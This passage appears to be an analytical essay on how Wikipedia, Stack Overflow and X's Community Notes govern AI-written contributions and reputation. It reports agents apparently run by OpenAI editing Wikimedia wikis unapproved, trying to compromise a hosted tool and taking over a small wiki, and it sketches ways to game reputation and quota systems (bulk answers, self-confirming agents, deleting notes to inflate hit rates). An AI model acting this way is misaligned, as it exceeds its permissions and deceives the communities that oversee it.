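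Reviewers who rely on style to identify AI-written text will accuse innocent people. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 new articles are AI-written, and that reviewers flag 80 percent of those but also 4 percent of the human-written ones. They would flag 40 AI-written articles and 38 human-written ones. Nearly half of their accusations would be false, even though they are quite good at telling the two apart, because there are so many more human-written articles.

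The English guideline is meant to limit this. Quartz reports that it tells reviewers not to act on style alone, because some people naturally write like a language model. Reviewers should also consider the contributor's editing record and whether the text meets the content rules. An editing record therefore has a new use on Wikipedia, as evidence that the editor wrote the text. This helps established editors most, since newcomers, who already bear most of ClueBot NG's mistakes, have the least editing history to show.

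A long record doesn't always help, either. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a discussion on a site for people who run online forums, an editor with 16 years on Wikipedia describes being wrongly accused of adding AI text to an article they had mostly written. The editor complained to English Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, its highest body for disputes, and to the Wikimedia Foundation. The committee summarily dismissed the complaint, and the Foundation rejected it without giving a reason.

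The same editor points to a dispute over the article on Fern Cave, a site of cultural importance to the Modoc people of California. The article's author had to deny four times that they had used AI, and the person questioning them hid text in the discussion to expose any AI-written reply. The author's replies showed no sign of being affected by the hidden text. The editor also mentions credible reports that several people left German Wikipedia after unfair accusations. This is a one-sided account from someone still involved in a dispute, and it doesn't show how common such cases are. The guideline's supporters knew of the risk, however, since the discussion that produced the guideline aimed partly to protect users from unfair accusations.

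Someone wrongly accused of using AI has no easy remedy, unlike an editor whose work ClueBot NG wrongly reverts, because people find it very difficult to prove that they wrote something themselves. The German instruction not to block in doubtful cases protects those wrongly accused, but it also lets careful violators continue.

### Edits that took an investigation to trace

TomWikiAssist told editors that it was an AI agent and who ran it. On 5 October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation said it had found edits to its wikis by agents that it believes OpenAI operated. Nobody had told the Foundation about these agents. It found the edits by searching its records after reports of OpenAI's agents misbehaving on other sites.

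Almost all of these edits were tests in sandboxes, the practice areas of a wiki, and none were on pages that general readers would see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool, which the Foundation considered potentially malicious. Nobody had asked the community to approve the agents as bots, according to the statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026).

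Agents also tried and failed to compromise a note-taking tool that the Foundation hosts. They sent millions of automated requests to the Foundation's sites, which may have contributed to a partial outage of a data service in May. The Foundation found no evidence that the agents had compromised its systems or data, or had used its sites to coordinate. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment. Reuters reported in September that, in a separate incident in Germany, OpenAI agents took over DseWiki, a small programming wiki, and used it as a message board. TechSpot stresses that DseWiki was not German Wikipedia.

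The edits did little harm, but the Foundation found them hard to trace. *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Selena Deckelmann, the Foundation's chief product and technology officer, expressed concern about "the difficulty and effort involved in investigating and attributing this activity". Even with security staff and access to its own server records, the Foundation says only that it "believes" OpenAI ran the agents. Volunteer editors, who see far less, would have had little chance of connecting a few sandbox edits to a company.

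Deckelmann asked that AI companies at least make their agents easy for non-profit sites to identify, so that the sites can choose how to deal with them. Identification alone would not restore the incentive that Wikipedia's bot system relies on, because a company that never applied for approval has no standing among the editors to lose.

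## Stack Overflow: generated answers lose their reputation points

Stack Overflow, which opened in 2008, also bans AI-written contributions. Wikipedia editors judge one another largely by reading past edits, but Stack Overflow gives every account a public points total and grants more privileges as the total rises. The company that owns the site and the volunteers who moderate it have fought over how to treat generated answers.

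### What an answer earns

Stack Overflow's *What is reputation?*, a help page for the company's workplace version, describes a points scale that the public site also uses. Every account starts at 1 point. The author of a question or answer gains 10 points for each upvote and loses 2 for each downvote. An answerer gets another 15 if the asker accepts the answer. Votes and small edits can bring in at most 200 points a day, but accepted answers don't count towards that limit.

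The main privileges on Stack Overflow open at these totals:

| Points | Privilege |
|---|---|
| 15 | Vote posts up |
| 50 | Comment on anyone's posts |
| 125 | Vote posts down |
| 2,000 | Edit other people's posts without review |
| 3,000 | Vote to close questions |
| 10,000 | See deleted posts and use some moderator tools |
| 20,000 | Vote to delete badly rated answers |

This scale can reward answers that only look right. According to *Productivity Gain, Community Strain* (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, 2026), 55 percent of active users can vote up, but only 38 percent can vote down. Users also lose a point when they vote an answer down. An upvote adds five times as many points to the author's reputation as a downvote removes, so an author can gain points from an answer that most voters reject. Suppose three people vote up a generated answer because it reads well, while six others run the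 code, find that it fails and vote it down. The answer's public score is minus 3, but its author has gained 30 points and lost 12.

Answering first is also one of the quickest ways to gain points, and a language model can answer before a careful person has finished reading the question. The points system doesn't require most of an account's answers to be correct. If someone posted 100 generated answers a day and only one in five got a single upvote, the account would still reach the daily limit of 200 points, and after ten days it could edit other people's posts without review. In practice, limits on new accounts would slow this down, and somebody might notice.

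Before language models, writing a convincing answer took some knowledge of the subject and some time, which kept most bad answers out without anyone having to check them. Language models made it possible to post convincing answers without either, so the people who vote and moderate had to catch the bad ones.

### The ban and the strike

Moderators banned ChatGPT answers in December 2022, within a week of the chatbot's release. People had been flooding the site with them, and the moderators, quoted in *AI-generated answers temporarily banned on coding Q&A site Stack Overflow* (2022), said the answers "have a high rate of being incorrect". The ban was supposed to be temporary, pending a final decision. It was very popular with users, and Scholtz and colleagues report that the announcement reached a net score of 5,249, the highest ever on the forum where users discuss the rules.

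Moderators enforce the ban by deleting generated posts. In most cases a deleted post no longer counts towards anyone's reputation, so the author loses the points it earned. In the example above, an account that had earned 2,000 points from generated answers would drop back to 1 if moderators found and deleted them all.

Taking back the points is a weak deterrent. It leaves the author no worse off than before, apart from the wasted time, and an agent's time costs very little. If moderators find only half the answers, the author keeps the points from the rest. A real penalty requires something more, such as suspending an account that a person spent years building up, though suspension would hardly bother someone who opened an account just to post generated answers.

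The site's help pages later gave broader reasons for the ban. As DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* summarizes them, users expect answers from people, AI can't reliably cite its sources, and anyone who wanted an AI answer could easily have got one elsewhere. As models improve, the original complaint about errors should weaken, but the last argument gets stronger because people have less reason to visit Stack Overflow for an answer a chatbot could give them. That argument is also a reason to delete generated answers that are correct.

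The company undercut the ban the following spring. On 29 May 2023, it told moderators across Stack Exchange, its network of question-and-answer sites, that they could no longer act on a post solely because it seemed to be AI-generated. A match with known patterns or a positive result from a detection tool was not enough, according to *Stack Overflow Inc. changes policy regarding enforcement of AI-Generated posts*, a post on a sister site's forum. Moderators could still remove such a post if it broke another rule, such as one on quality.

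Detection tools can wrongly flag human writing, just as Wikipedia's reviewers can, so there was a case for restraint. But the instruction covered moderators' own judgement as well as the tools, which left them almost no way to enforce the ban. They would have had to show that each answer was bad on its merits, which is slow.

Moderators went on strike in June. In an open letter quoted in *Moderation Strike*, they objected that "AI-generated content is de facto allowed on the network". They also complained that the company had given them stricter instructions in private than it had published. By 22 June, more than 23 percent of moderators on the network had stopped work, including over 70 percent of those on Stack Overflow. Scholtz and colleagues found a visible dip in the number of questions closed during the strike, and a moderator's screenshot from the time shows a backlog of user reports.

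The strike ended on 2 August 2023 with a compromise. Moderators could again remove posts that showed strong signs of AI use, and the company promised to keep providing access to the site's data. English Wikipedia's 2026 guideline is a similar compromise.

The "temporary" ban lasted longer than the dispute. According to DevClass, it was still in force when the company later experimented with AI answers on other sites. In June 2026, the company built a separate site for agents to post on.

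### What the ban changed

The best evidence on the ban's effects comes from *Unraveling the Impact*, a paper in *Information Systems Research*. It compares Stack Overflow with AskProgramming, a Reddit forum, before and after the ban. Its method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change on AskProgramming from the change on Stack Overflow. For example, if upvotes per answer had risen by 0.3 on Stack Overflow and by 0.1 on AskProgramming, the ban's estimated effect would be an increase of 0.2.

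Relative to those on AskProgramming, answers on Stack Overflow became longer, more linguistically complex and more positive in tone, and they received more upvotes. The ban had no discernible effect on how people wrote their questions. After the ban, users posted fewer questions and answers, and a supplementary analysis suggests that fewer people contributed for the first time.

The timing of the ban makes it hard to establish that it improved quality and reduced participation. The ban followed ChatGPT's release so closely that nearly all the data from before the ban also predates ChatGPT, and all the later data reflects both. The comparison with AskProgramming separates the two effects only if ChatGPT affected both sites equally. That seems doubtful, because Stack Overflow accepts only narrow technical questions, which are the kind a chatbot can most easily handle. If ChatGPT drew more people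 away from Stack Overflow than from AskProgramming, the comparison would wrongly count that difference as an effect of the ban.

The paper has two further checks. The first uses Italy's temporary nationwide ban on ChatGPT in 2023, which has the advantage of coming months after the chatbot's release. Because the ban came from outside the site, it is a better test of how people write without ChatGPT than of whether a site's own rule discourages contributions. The second is an experiment in which 440 people responded to scenarios. When a site restricted AI content, contributors made more effort to signal their own knowledge.

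That second result complicates the finding on quality, because users may write longer and more elaborate answers partly to show that a person wrote them. Upvotes don't settle the matter, because they measure what readers thought of an answer, and the original worry was that readers would approve of wrong ones. The study gives some reason to think that the ban improved answers in readers' eyes, but it is still unclear whether it made them more accurate.

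### How much of the decline is due to AI

Activity on the site has since collapsed. Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026) reports, from the site's public database, that people asked 207,000 questions in March 2014 and 1,304 in July 2026. In *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On*, a blogger who counted the July questions a different way got 1,346, or about 43 a day. The decline was still rapid in the preceding months, as *cq*, a Mozilla.ai blog post, gives 3,862 questions for a month towards the end of 2025.

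AI can't explain the whole decline, which began around 2014, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead*. One common explanation for the early losses is that the site treated newcomers harshly. A 2023 study of 968 posts by new users found that 49 percent ran into obstacles such as a closed question, no reply or an unexplained negative score.

The decline sped up after ChatGPT, however. Monthly questions roughly halved between 2014 and 2022, to a little over 100,000. At that rate, a rough projection gives more than 70,000 questions in July 2026. Instead, the number has halved about every seven months since ChatGPT's release. Unfriendly moderation predated this free chatbot, so AI is probably responsible for most of the gap. Some of its effect would be indirect, because when people who answer questions leave, those who still ask are less likely to get help and leave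 too.

The company blames AI tools for taking over simple questions, according to Tech Times' *Stack Overflow for Agents Enters Beta* (2026). It disputes that the site is dying. Its head of community, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), wrote that such predictions confuse "a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge". This argument has some merit, because the count of new questions excludes people who read the 24 million old ones, directly or through a chatbot trained on them.

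But the points system depends on new activity. If every question asked in July 2026 had received one accepted answer with two upvotes, worth 35 points, the total would have been about 46,000 points. That is enough for about 15 people to reach the 3,000 needed to vote on closing questions. Old answers also still earn points. A high score now mostly reflects work that someone did years ago, and newcomers have little chance of earning one, however good their answers are.

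### Generated answers that belong to nobody

While the ban stayed in place, the company looked for other ways to offer AI answers. It tested one, called Answer Assistant, on three smaller Stack Exchange sites, for arts and crafts, Raspberry Pi computers and user experience design. DevClass reports that each site's moderators had to agree to take part. The software generated an answer but kept it hidden until users with at least 50 reputation points had checked it and, if necessary, edited it. The site then published the answer under a bot's name.

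This arrangement avoids two of the problems that led to the ban. A person sees each answer before it can mislead anyone, and nobody can collect points by passing off a model's work as their own. Its weakness is the low requirement for checkers, since fifty points is only five upvotes. Some users may not need even those, because anyone with 200 points on one Stack Exchange site normally gets a bonus of 100 on joining another. Unless the experiment made an exception, a programmer with a modest record on Stack Overflow could have approved answers on an unrelated site on their first day there. Users' response to the announcement was largely negative.

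Stack Overflow released AI Assist, a chatbot on its site, to everyone in December 2025. According to the company's *AI for Developers, by Developers* (2025), the system first searches for relevant posts on the company's sites, then summarizes them and credits the people who wrote them. A language model checks the summary against the question and adds to it where necessary. If the search finds nothing relevant, the model answers by itself.

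Critics on Meta Stack Overflow, the site's discussion forum, say AI Assist contradicts the ban. It does contradict one argument for the ban in the help pages, that providing AI answers on Stack Overflow makes no sense because people can get them elsewhere. But the ban was also meant to protect the points system, which AI Assist doesn't affect. Its answers are part of a chat, so they don't compete with human answers for votes, and users know from the start that they are talking to a machine. The company says it considers credit to human contributors "non-negotiable".

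Many contributors already doubted that promise. In May 2024 the company agreed to supply the site's content to OpenAI, and Scholtz and colleagues found that the company's post about the deal had a net score of minus 1,065. Some users deleted their old answers or replaced them with gibberish in protest. A popular comment on the company's AI plans complained that "We are literally curating Google's data set for free". Scholtz and colleagues sampled comments only from people with more than 1,000 points, who had put the most work into the site and had the most reason to feel aggrieved. Points were a form of thanks from other programmers, and the company was now earning money from work for which these contributors had received nothing else.

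### A separate site where agents earn reputation

In June 2026 the company launched Stack Overflow for Agents, where AI agents post and earn reputation. An agent may spend 20 minutes working out how to handle a software change, but the solution disappears when the session ends, so another agent has to work it out again. On the new site, agents can share what they find.

According to Stack Overflow's announcement (2026), an agent searches the site before starting a task. If it finds nothing useful and solves the problem itself, it drafts a post, which can be a question, a "TIL" ("today I learned", an account of one specific fix) or a "blueprint" (a design that others can reuse). Agents and people who later try the solution report whether it worked and what they had to change. Agents earn reputation for these reports, which the company calls verification, and not for writing posts.

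This is a sensible reversal of the original scale. Points for posting made sense when good answers were scarce. Now a model can produce any number of plausible answers, but evidence that they work is scarce. Agents can supply it by running the code. An agent that tests a fix in a real project may well provide better evidence than a person who votes for it after a quick read.

But a report is only useful if the agent ran the test, and writing "this worked for me" takes no more effort than writing a plausible answer. One operator could also have several agents confirm one another's posts, a small Sybil attack. Even honest agents might miss the same errors if they run on the same model. The site could reduce these risks by counting reports from one operator's agents as one, or by asking for proof of the test, such as a log.

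The company's main safeguard is that each agent has a human owner, who has claimed it with their Stack Overflow login and whose name and score appear on its profile. The company says that an agent's performance is "directly tied to your established human reputation". Wikipedia's bot policy similarly makes a person answerable for the machine, but a Wikipedia bot never acquires any standing of its own.

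How much protection this gives depends on the owner's reputation. The sample profile in the announcement is for JonnyFive, an agent belonging to the company's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, and lists his reputation as 101. An account that starts with 1 point reaches that total with the 100-point bonus for experience on another site. Seeing the same number beside a stranger's agent would tell a reader very little about whether to trust it. An owner with 50,000 points has far more to lose, but the announcement doesn't specify how many points, if any, an owner loses when an agent's advice is wrong.

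There is similar doubt about human review. InfoQ's *AI Coding Agents Get a Stack Overflow of Their Own* (2026) reports that nothing appears on the site without a person's approval. The company itself says only that an instruction file tells the agent to show its owner the draft before publishing. Most agents will probably comply, but the file can't force them to, and an owner in a hurry could tell the agent to skip the step or approve every draft unread. Tech Times also describes an automated check on whether the code is correct, which would catch some bad posts whatever the owner did.

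Stack Overflow's existing users did not welcome the new site. The launch post on the company's discussion forum had fallen to minus 48 votes when *Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents*, a blog post about the launch, reported the score. Operators were more interested, and by October they were creating agents there at up to ten times the earlier rate, helped by a plugin for ChatGPT, according to EconoTimes' *Stack Overflow for Agents Saw Creation Rise Up to 10 Times* (2026).

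The site was still running in early December 2026, when the PHP Architect podcast episode *My AI Agent Posts to Stack Overflow Now, with Alex Lato* discussed how it uses verification and trust scores to assess what is reliable. Agents there mostly write up fixes and designs, and use the question-and-answer format less. They rarely compete with people for the same readers or points, unlike the AI writers on Community Notes, whose work is judged by the same raters as everyone else's.

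## Community Notes: AI writers that earn the right to publish beside humans

Community Notes are short, sourced corrections that volunteers write and rate on the social network X. X began the program in January 2021 and admitted the first AI writer on 2 September 2025. An AI writer must pass a test before it can publish. After that, the number of notes it may publish each day depends on how people rate its work.

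### How a note comes to be shown

Raters mark a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. X uses a "bridging" algorithm, set out in *Birdwatch* (2022), to find notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. If X averaged the ratings, whichever political side had more raters could decide what everyone sees.

Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core of it. The algorithm predicts each rating as a sum:

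rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

Here μ is how generous raters are in general, and i_u is how generous this particular rater is. The product f_u × f_n measures how well the rater's viewpoint matches the note's slant. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness score, which measures its appeal to raters of any viewpoint. The algorithm picks the values that best fit all the ratings. It infers viewpoints only from people's past ratings, but according to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), these viewpoints line up closely with left and right in politics.

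Suppose the first two terms add up to 0.5 for everyone, and viewpoints are −1 for raters on the left and +1 for raters on the right. Ninety people on the left give note A an average of 1.0, and ten people on the right give it 0.2, so its overall average is 0.92. The algorithm attributes most of this to slant (f_n = −0.4), leaving a score of only 0.1. Note B averages slightly less, 0.90, but both sides rate it equally, so it has no slant and its score is 0.4. X is much more likely to show note B.

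The real algorithm also pulls every score towards zero, and a note needs many ratings to overcome that pull. It takes about ten ratings for a note to become Helpful, which means X shows it to everyone, and about five for it to be judged not helpful. Most notes never get a verdict. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 91 percent of posts with a proposed note never show one. It also reports that notes have typically appeared after about 80 percent of a post's engagement. More notes, written sooner, would therefore be useful if people rate them.

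### Earning the right to publish

Anyone can build an AI writer through X's public interface. The writer needs its own X account with a verified email address and phone number. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the rules in detail in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X and the Grok chatbot.

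A new AI writer first submits test notes that raters don't see. It may publish once its latest 50 notes pass three automated checks:

- At least 95 percent must have links that work.
- At least 98 percent must get past a classifier that looks for harassment and abuse.
- Enough of them must score well on ClaimOpinion, a small language model that predicts whether raters will feel a note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion.

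The third check, in which X compares the test notes' scores with those of past Helpful notes, is easier to pass than it sounds. At least 30 percent of the test notes must score above the 20th percentile of Helpful notes, and no more than 30 percent may score below the 5th percentile. An AI writer can therefore pass this check even if 15 of its 50 test notes score lower than 95 percent of past Helpful notes.

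The three checks don't cover whether a note is true, so a false note with a working link and a neutral tone would pass them all. Of the 65 accounts that began the process, 13 never submitted the 50 notes. Only 5 of the other 52 failed, all of them on ClaimOpinion. Generating 50 test notes also takes a language model very little compute, so the requirement is a weak barrier to entry, and the serious test comes after admission.

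### A quota tied to the hit rate

Once admitted, an AI writer gets a daily limit based mainly on its hit rate. The hit rate is the number of Helpful notes minus the number rated not helpful, divided by all notes counted. The limit is 15 notes a day at a hit rate of 5 percent, 50 at 10 percent, 200 at 15 percent and 500 at 20 percent or more.

A writer with 200 counted notes, 30 helpful and 10 not helpful, has a hit rate of (30 − 10) / 200, or 10 percent, and may publish 50 notes a day. With 45 helpful and 5 not helpful, the hit rate is 20 percent and the limit is 500 notes a day, ten times as high. In both cases, raters gave no verdict on most of the notes.

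The average human would do badly under this rule. Miller and colleagues report that people's notes end up helpful 10.4 percent of the time and not helpful 9.0 percent of the time, leaving out those with too few ratings to judge. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives a hit rate of 1.4 percent, which would earn about four notes a day, raised to five by a fixed minimum. The quota doesn't apply to people, and it would limit few of them if it did. Someone writing five notes a day would produce more than 1,000 in seven months. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think tank's study of public data from September 2025 to March 2026, found only one human account that had written that many.

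A writer also can't exceed five times its average daily output over the past month, so reaching 500 notes a day requires an average of at least 100. If raters reject three of its last five notes that got a verdict, the limit drops to 5 a day, and if they reject eight of the last ten, it drops to 2. These cuts apply even to writers with a long good record. This partly addresses the worry that an operator could swap the model behind a trusted account, because a worse model would lose most of its allowance after a few bad notes.

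The formula has a gap, though, because writers can delete their own notes, and a deleted note still counts in the total but no longer counts as not helpful. Suppose 45 of a writer's 200 notes are helpful and 25 are on course to be rated not helpful. The writer's hit rate will be 10 percent if it leaves them all up, but 20 percent if it deletes 20 of the bad ones in time. SpaceXAI's own AI writer has a model that checks ratings every minute and deletes notes that look likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. This spares raters some work, but it also makes the hit rate partly a measure of how quickly a writer withdraws its mistakes. Miller and colleagues allow for this in their own comparisons by counting deleted notes as low quality.

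A good record also gives an AI writer more posts to choose from:

| Feed | Posts a day | What puts a post there | Record required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 428 | Several users ask for a note, with the strongest demand | None beyond admission |
| Large | 2,308 | Several users ask for a note | 100 notes written, hit rate of at least 5%, at most 10% not helpful |
| XL | 6,489 | One user asks for a note | Same as Large |
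| XXL | 24,389 | One indirect sign, such as a user asking Grok if the post is true | Same as Large, plus at least 100 more helpful than not helpful notes in 90 days |

The larger feeds also carry newer posts: the median post is about three hours old in the XXL feed, compared with ten hours in the Small feed. Early notes get more ratings, and notes with more ratings can reach a high score more easily, so access to newer posts helps writers with good records improve them further. Meeting the requirement for the XXL feed also gives writers access to the live rating data that the deletion model depends on.

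Human writers can earn a smaller version of this advantage. X names them "top writers" if they have a lifetime hit rate of at least 4 percent and at least 10 more helpful notes than not helpful ones. Only 3.5 percent of active human writers qualified in June 2026. X gives top writers' notes priority when it notifies raters, among other benefits.

### Why only people rate

AI notes carry a purple label on the rating form and go through the same algorithm as notes by human writers, but AI writers can't rate notes. BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts* reports that X said at launch that AI writers "must earn the ability to write notes" and could lose abilities later.

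Li and colleagues, several of whom work for X, had argued for this division of labour before the launch. In their view, trust in Community Notes depends much more on who evaluates the notes than on who drafts them. If software also evaluated the notes, the program would risk becoming another form of top-down fact-checking, which many people distrust. Human ratings are also useful training data, because AI writers can learn from them what people of different viewpoints accept.

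There is also a more practical reason to keep openly automated accounts out of rating. The algorithm classifies raters only by their past ratings, which a machine could manufacture. One operator could run two sets of accounts, have one rate like the left and the other like the right for a few months, and then have both approve the same note. The algorithm would count this as agreement across the political divide. X has some defences, such as comparing a note's score with the score it gets from randomly chosen raters, but excluding these accounts at least avoids giving operators an approved way to automate ratings.

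R Street disagrees with a complete ban. It argues that the shortage of ratings is now the main constraint, and proposes AI raters trained to represent different political outlooks. Their ratings would carry a label and count less than a person's. This might clear the backlog, but a simulated conservative's approval is only a prediction of what conservatives think. If the prediction is systematically wrong, AI writers would soon learn to exploit the error, and no human objection would stop them.

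Software already makes many of the decisions about which notes raters see. In June 2026, SpaceXAI's writer drafted roughly 240,000 notes for posts in its queues. Its own filters, some of them trained on past ratings, discarded all but about 40,000, so people had the final say on about a sixth of the drafts.

X also can't be sure that every account outside the official interface belongs to a person writing by hand. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes one such account, Hilarious Ridge Hoopoe, that produced over 50,000 notes in a year to warn users about deceptive websites.

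### Do AI notes do better?

AI notes appear to do much better than human notes in R Street's figures. In seven months, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes. X showed 18.0 percent of them, compared with 8.9 percent of human notes. Raters rejected 2.3 percent of AI notes and 4.1 percent of human notes. Among notes that got a verdict, raters found 88.8 percent of AI notes helpful, compared with 68.5 percent of human ones.

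Li and Bakker found the opposite on the simplest measure, the share of notes that X showed. They built their own AI writer, ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026, and compared its 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same posts. X showed 13.07 percent of the AI notes and 18.02 percent of the human ones.

Most of this conflict comes from the choice of posts. R Street compared AI notes with every human note on X. People can write about anything, including obscure posts that few raters will see, whereas AI writers at that time worked from posts other users had already flagged. When Li and Bakker looked only at posts their AI had written about, the human success rate was twice R Street's figure for humans in general. So much of the AI advantage in R Street's data probably comes from which posts the AI writers covered. R Street also counted every account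 outside the official interface as human, which would include any bot that mass-produces notes, like Hilarious Ridge Hoopoe.

Li and Bakker's raw comparison is biased in the other direction, against the AI notes. Their AI could write only after enough users had flagged a post, so on posts with both kinds of note, 66 percent of the human notes came first. The human notes received a median of 51 ratings and the AI notes 22, and the algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings.

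To correct for this, they kept only the ratings from people who had rated every note on a given post, and ran X's algorithm again. This left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes. The AI notes now had a higher average score, 0.21 against 0.18. They were also slightly more likely to qualify as Helpful, at 2.40 percent against 1.89 percent, but that difference could easily be chance. (Both percentages are low because the method throws away most of the ratings.)

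The best evidence that an AI writer can match or beat people comes from cases where the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post. Raters scored the two notes equally 71 percent of the time. In the remaining cases, they preferred the AI note 54.4 percent of the time, which is a modest margin.

The size of the advantage also depended on the raters' politics, though Li and Bakker describe AI notes as receiving better ratings across the political spectrum. In the version of their analysis that sorts raters into three groups, the AI advantage was about 0.10 on the 0-to-1 scale among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. That small advantage among right-leaning raters matters a great deal because the Community Notes algorithm looks for agreement between the two sides.

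The AI writers also differ greatly from one another. R Street found that the seven busiest AI accounts all had success rates above 86 percent among notes with a verdict, while two smaller accounts had rates of 31.6 and 46.2 percent, well below the human average. Li and Bakker's AI did best on health claims and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful, and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content.

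Miller and colleagues measured SpaceXAI's own AI, the Community Writer, over four weeks in June 2026. It wrote 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of Helpful notes, but used only 22 percent of the ratings. On posts where both it and someone else had an undeleted note, its note was first 60 percent of the time. Li and Bakker's AI was usually late because it had to wait for users to flag a post several times, but the Community Writer had access to the XXL feed, where a single indirect sign is enough.

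These are a company's figures about its own product, and the comparison doesn't adjust for differences in cost or in the posts each writer could see. But X publishes the notes and ratings, and SpaceXAI has released the writer's code, so outsiders can check much of it.

### Whose writers they are

In less than a year, AI accounts went from writing a small share of visible notes to writing just over half. CJR counted eight AI accounts in November 2025, which wrote 5 to 10 percent of the notes the public saw each day. Indicator's *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* ranked one AI account, Zesty Walnut Grackle, ahead of every human contributor. The AI share of Helpful notes averaged 11 percent in December and about 18 percent in early January, according to Indicator's *Grok, is this true?*. Indicator later found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 percent of all visible notes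 in the first three weeks of May 2026.

It was hard to tell who ran the AI writers, because X gives contributors, including AI writers, invented bird names to protect their identity. Some operators have chosen to come forward, though they didn't have to. Nathan Young's *World's First AI Community Note* announced the first AI note that X showed. Mahadevan, in *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, publishes a running account of what his AI writer, Kind Raspberry Chickadee, does each day.

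As a result, outside observers seem to have misjudged the situation. In May, Indicator wrote that power over the program was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". R Street said it could not determine who ran the accounts, but also claimed that small operators, often individuals, had deployed the most productive ones. It then used that claim to argue against state AI laws, which it said such people would struggle to comply with.

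By autumn it was clear that X itself was the largest operator. Miller and colleagues confirmed in September that the Community Writer uses several accounts. In October, DiResta reported in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) that X runs the six AI writers that dominate Community Notes. DiResta, a longtime researcher of election rumours, was building an independent AI writer at the time. If X's accounts already led by March, R Street's argument about small operators was based on the output of one of the world's best-funded AI companies.

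Raters can see from the label on a note that an AI wrote it, but not whose AI it was. Ownership matters here because X also sets the rules, runs the algorithm and decides which posts go into which feed. Miller and colleagues respond that the Community Writer runs outside the company's internal systems, uses only the public interface, and faces the same tests, quotas and raters as any other AI. They have also published its code and a list of its accounts.

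These are real safeguards against favouritism, but the company can still write rules that suit the kind of AI writer it has. The quota shows how this might happen unintentionally. The limit of 500 notes a day applies to each account, so an operator with several accounts can go well beyond it. The Community Writer submitted about 1,400 notes a day in June. Wikipedia avoids this problem by attaching a bot's record to its operator, whereas Community Notes keeps a separate record for each account, even when one company runs six of them.

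Concentration also makes the program fragile. If X switched off its AI writer, about half of the visible notes would stop appearing. A handful of systems also choose many of the posts that get corrected, so their blind spots become the program's. Indicator observed that the languages and topics AI writers cover reflect how their operators set them up.

### Extra notes or replaced writers

X has said from the start that AI writers are there to help people, not replace them, and Miller and colleagues argue that this has happened. The number of Helpful notes per day rose by 86 percent between September 2025 and September 2026. In June, 42 percent of posts with a Helpful note had no human proposal, and 30 percent had no AI proposal. They infer that people saw the AI notes, found them good enough and didn't propose their own.

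Indicator interprets the same trend as a takeover. When Indicator raised this with X, Keith Coleman, the vice president who runs the program, replied that "people clearly value notes from AI writers" and pointed to the growing number that appear on the site. He added that the most active contributors had asked for new features for AI writers, and that X had built them.

The published numbers allow a rough check. For every 100 Helpful notes a day before AI writers, there were 186 by September 2026. If the Community Writer still produced 52 percent of them, as it had in June, everyone else produced about 89. Some of those came from other AI writers, so the human total had probably fallen by more than a tenth. Readers still got far more Helpful notes than before. Both sides are therefore partly right, although most of the AI output looks like a net addition.

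It is unclear whether AI writers caused the human decline. R Street found that people kept proposing between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month up to March 2026, with no obvious drop as AI output grew. But AI writers were still producing only about an eighth of all notes by then. Indicator had described the program as in gentle decline even before AI writers became important. It cited research showing that people proposed far fewer notes after X let users ask Grok about a post directly, though the research did not establish that Grok was the cause. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) had also found weaknesses in how the program recruits and keeps authors.

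The 42 percent figure can't settle the question, because it doesn't show what people would have done without the AI note. Perhaps nobody would have written one, or perhaps someone meant to but found that an AI already had. X could find out by withholding a random selection of posts from all AI writers for a few weeks and counting how many human notes appeared on them.

Losing human writers would matter even if the total number of notes kept rising. Li and colleagues warned before the launch that people might lose their sense of ownership if AI dominated the program, and that the program might then lose raters as well as writers. People earn the right to write notes by rating well, and writing is the only substantial reward the program offers. If writing seems pointless, they have less reason to provide the ratings that AI writers depend on completely.

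X is also testing Collaborative Notes, which move people from writing to editing. A user asks for a note, an AI drafts it, and contributors rate it and suggest improvements. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) studies this process. Miller and colleagues left these notes out of their figures, so the share of notes that start with an AI draft is higher than they report.

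### Notes nobody needed

The most common complaint about AI notes is that they correct things that don't need correcting. In R Street's data, 50.6 percent of the "not helpful" ratings on AI notes included the reason "note not needed", compared with 42.4 percent for human notes. Li and Bakker found a larger gap on posts that had both kinds of note, 36.6 percent for AI notes and 25.7 percent for human notes, although they included "somewhat helpful" ratings.

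R Street describes an AI note that correctly identified where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke. Another accurately reported that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, but the post was about what people had said there. Young's first version had the same problem and produced many mediocre notes until he added a stronger filter for satire and rhetoric. The interface encourages this mistake because AI writers can only submit notes that call a post misleading, while people can also write notes saying that a post is fine.

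Each unneeded note takes up raters' time. R Street counted 277,282 ratings in which raters marked an AI note unnecessary, which comes to about 6,900 hours if each rating takes a minute and a half. But AI notes received 304 ratings for every note shown, compared with 908 for human notes. By these figures, AI writers are still a good use of raters' time overall.

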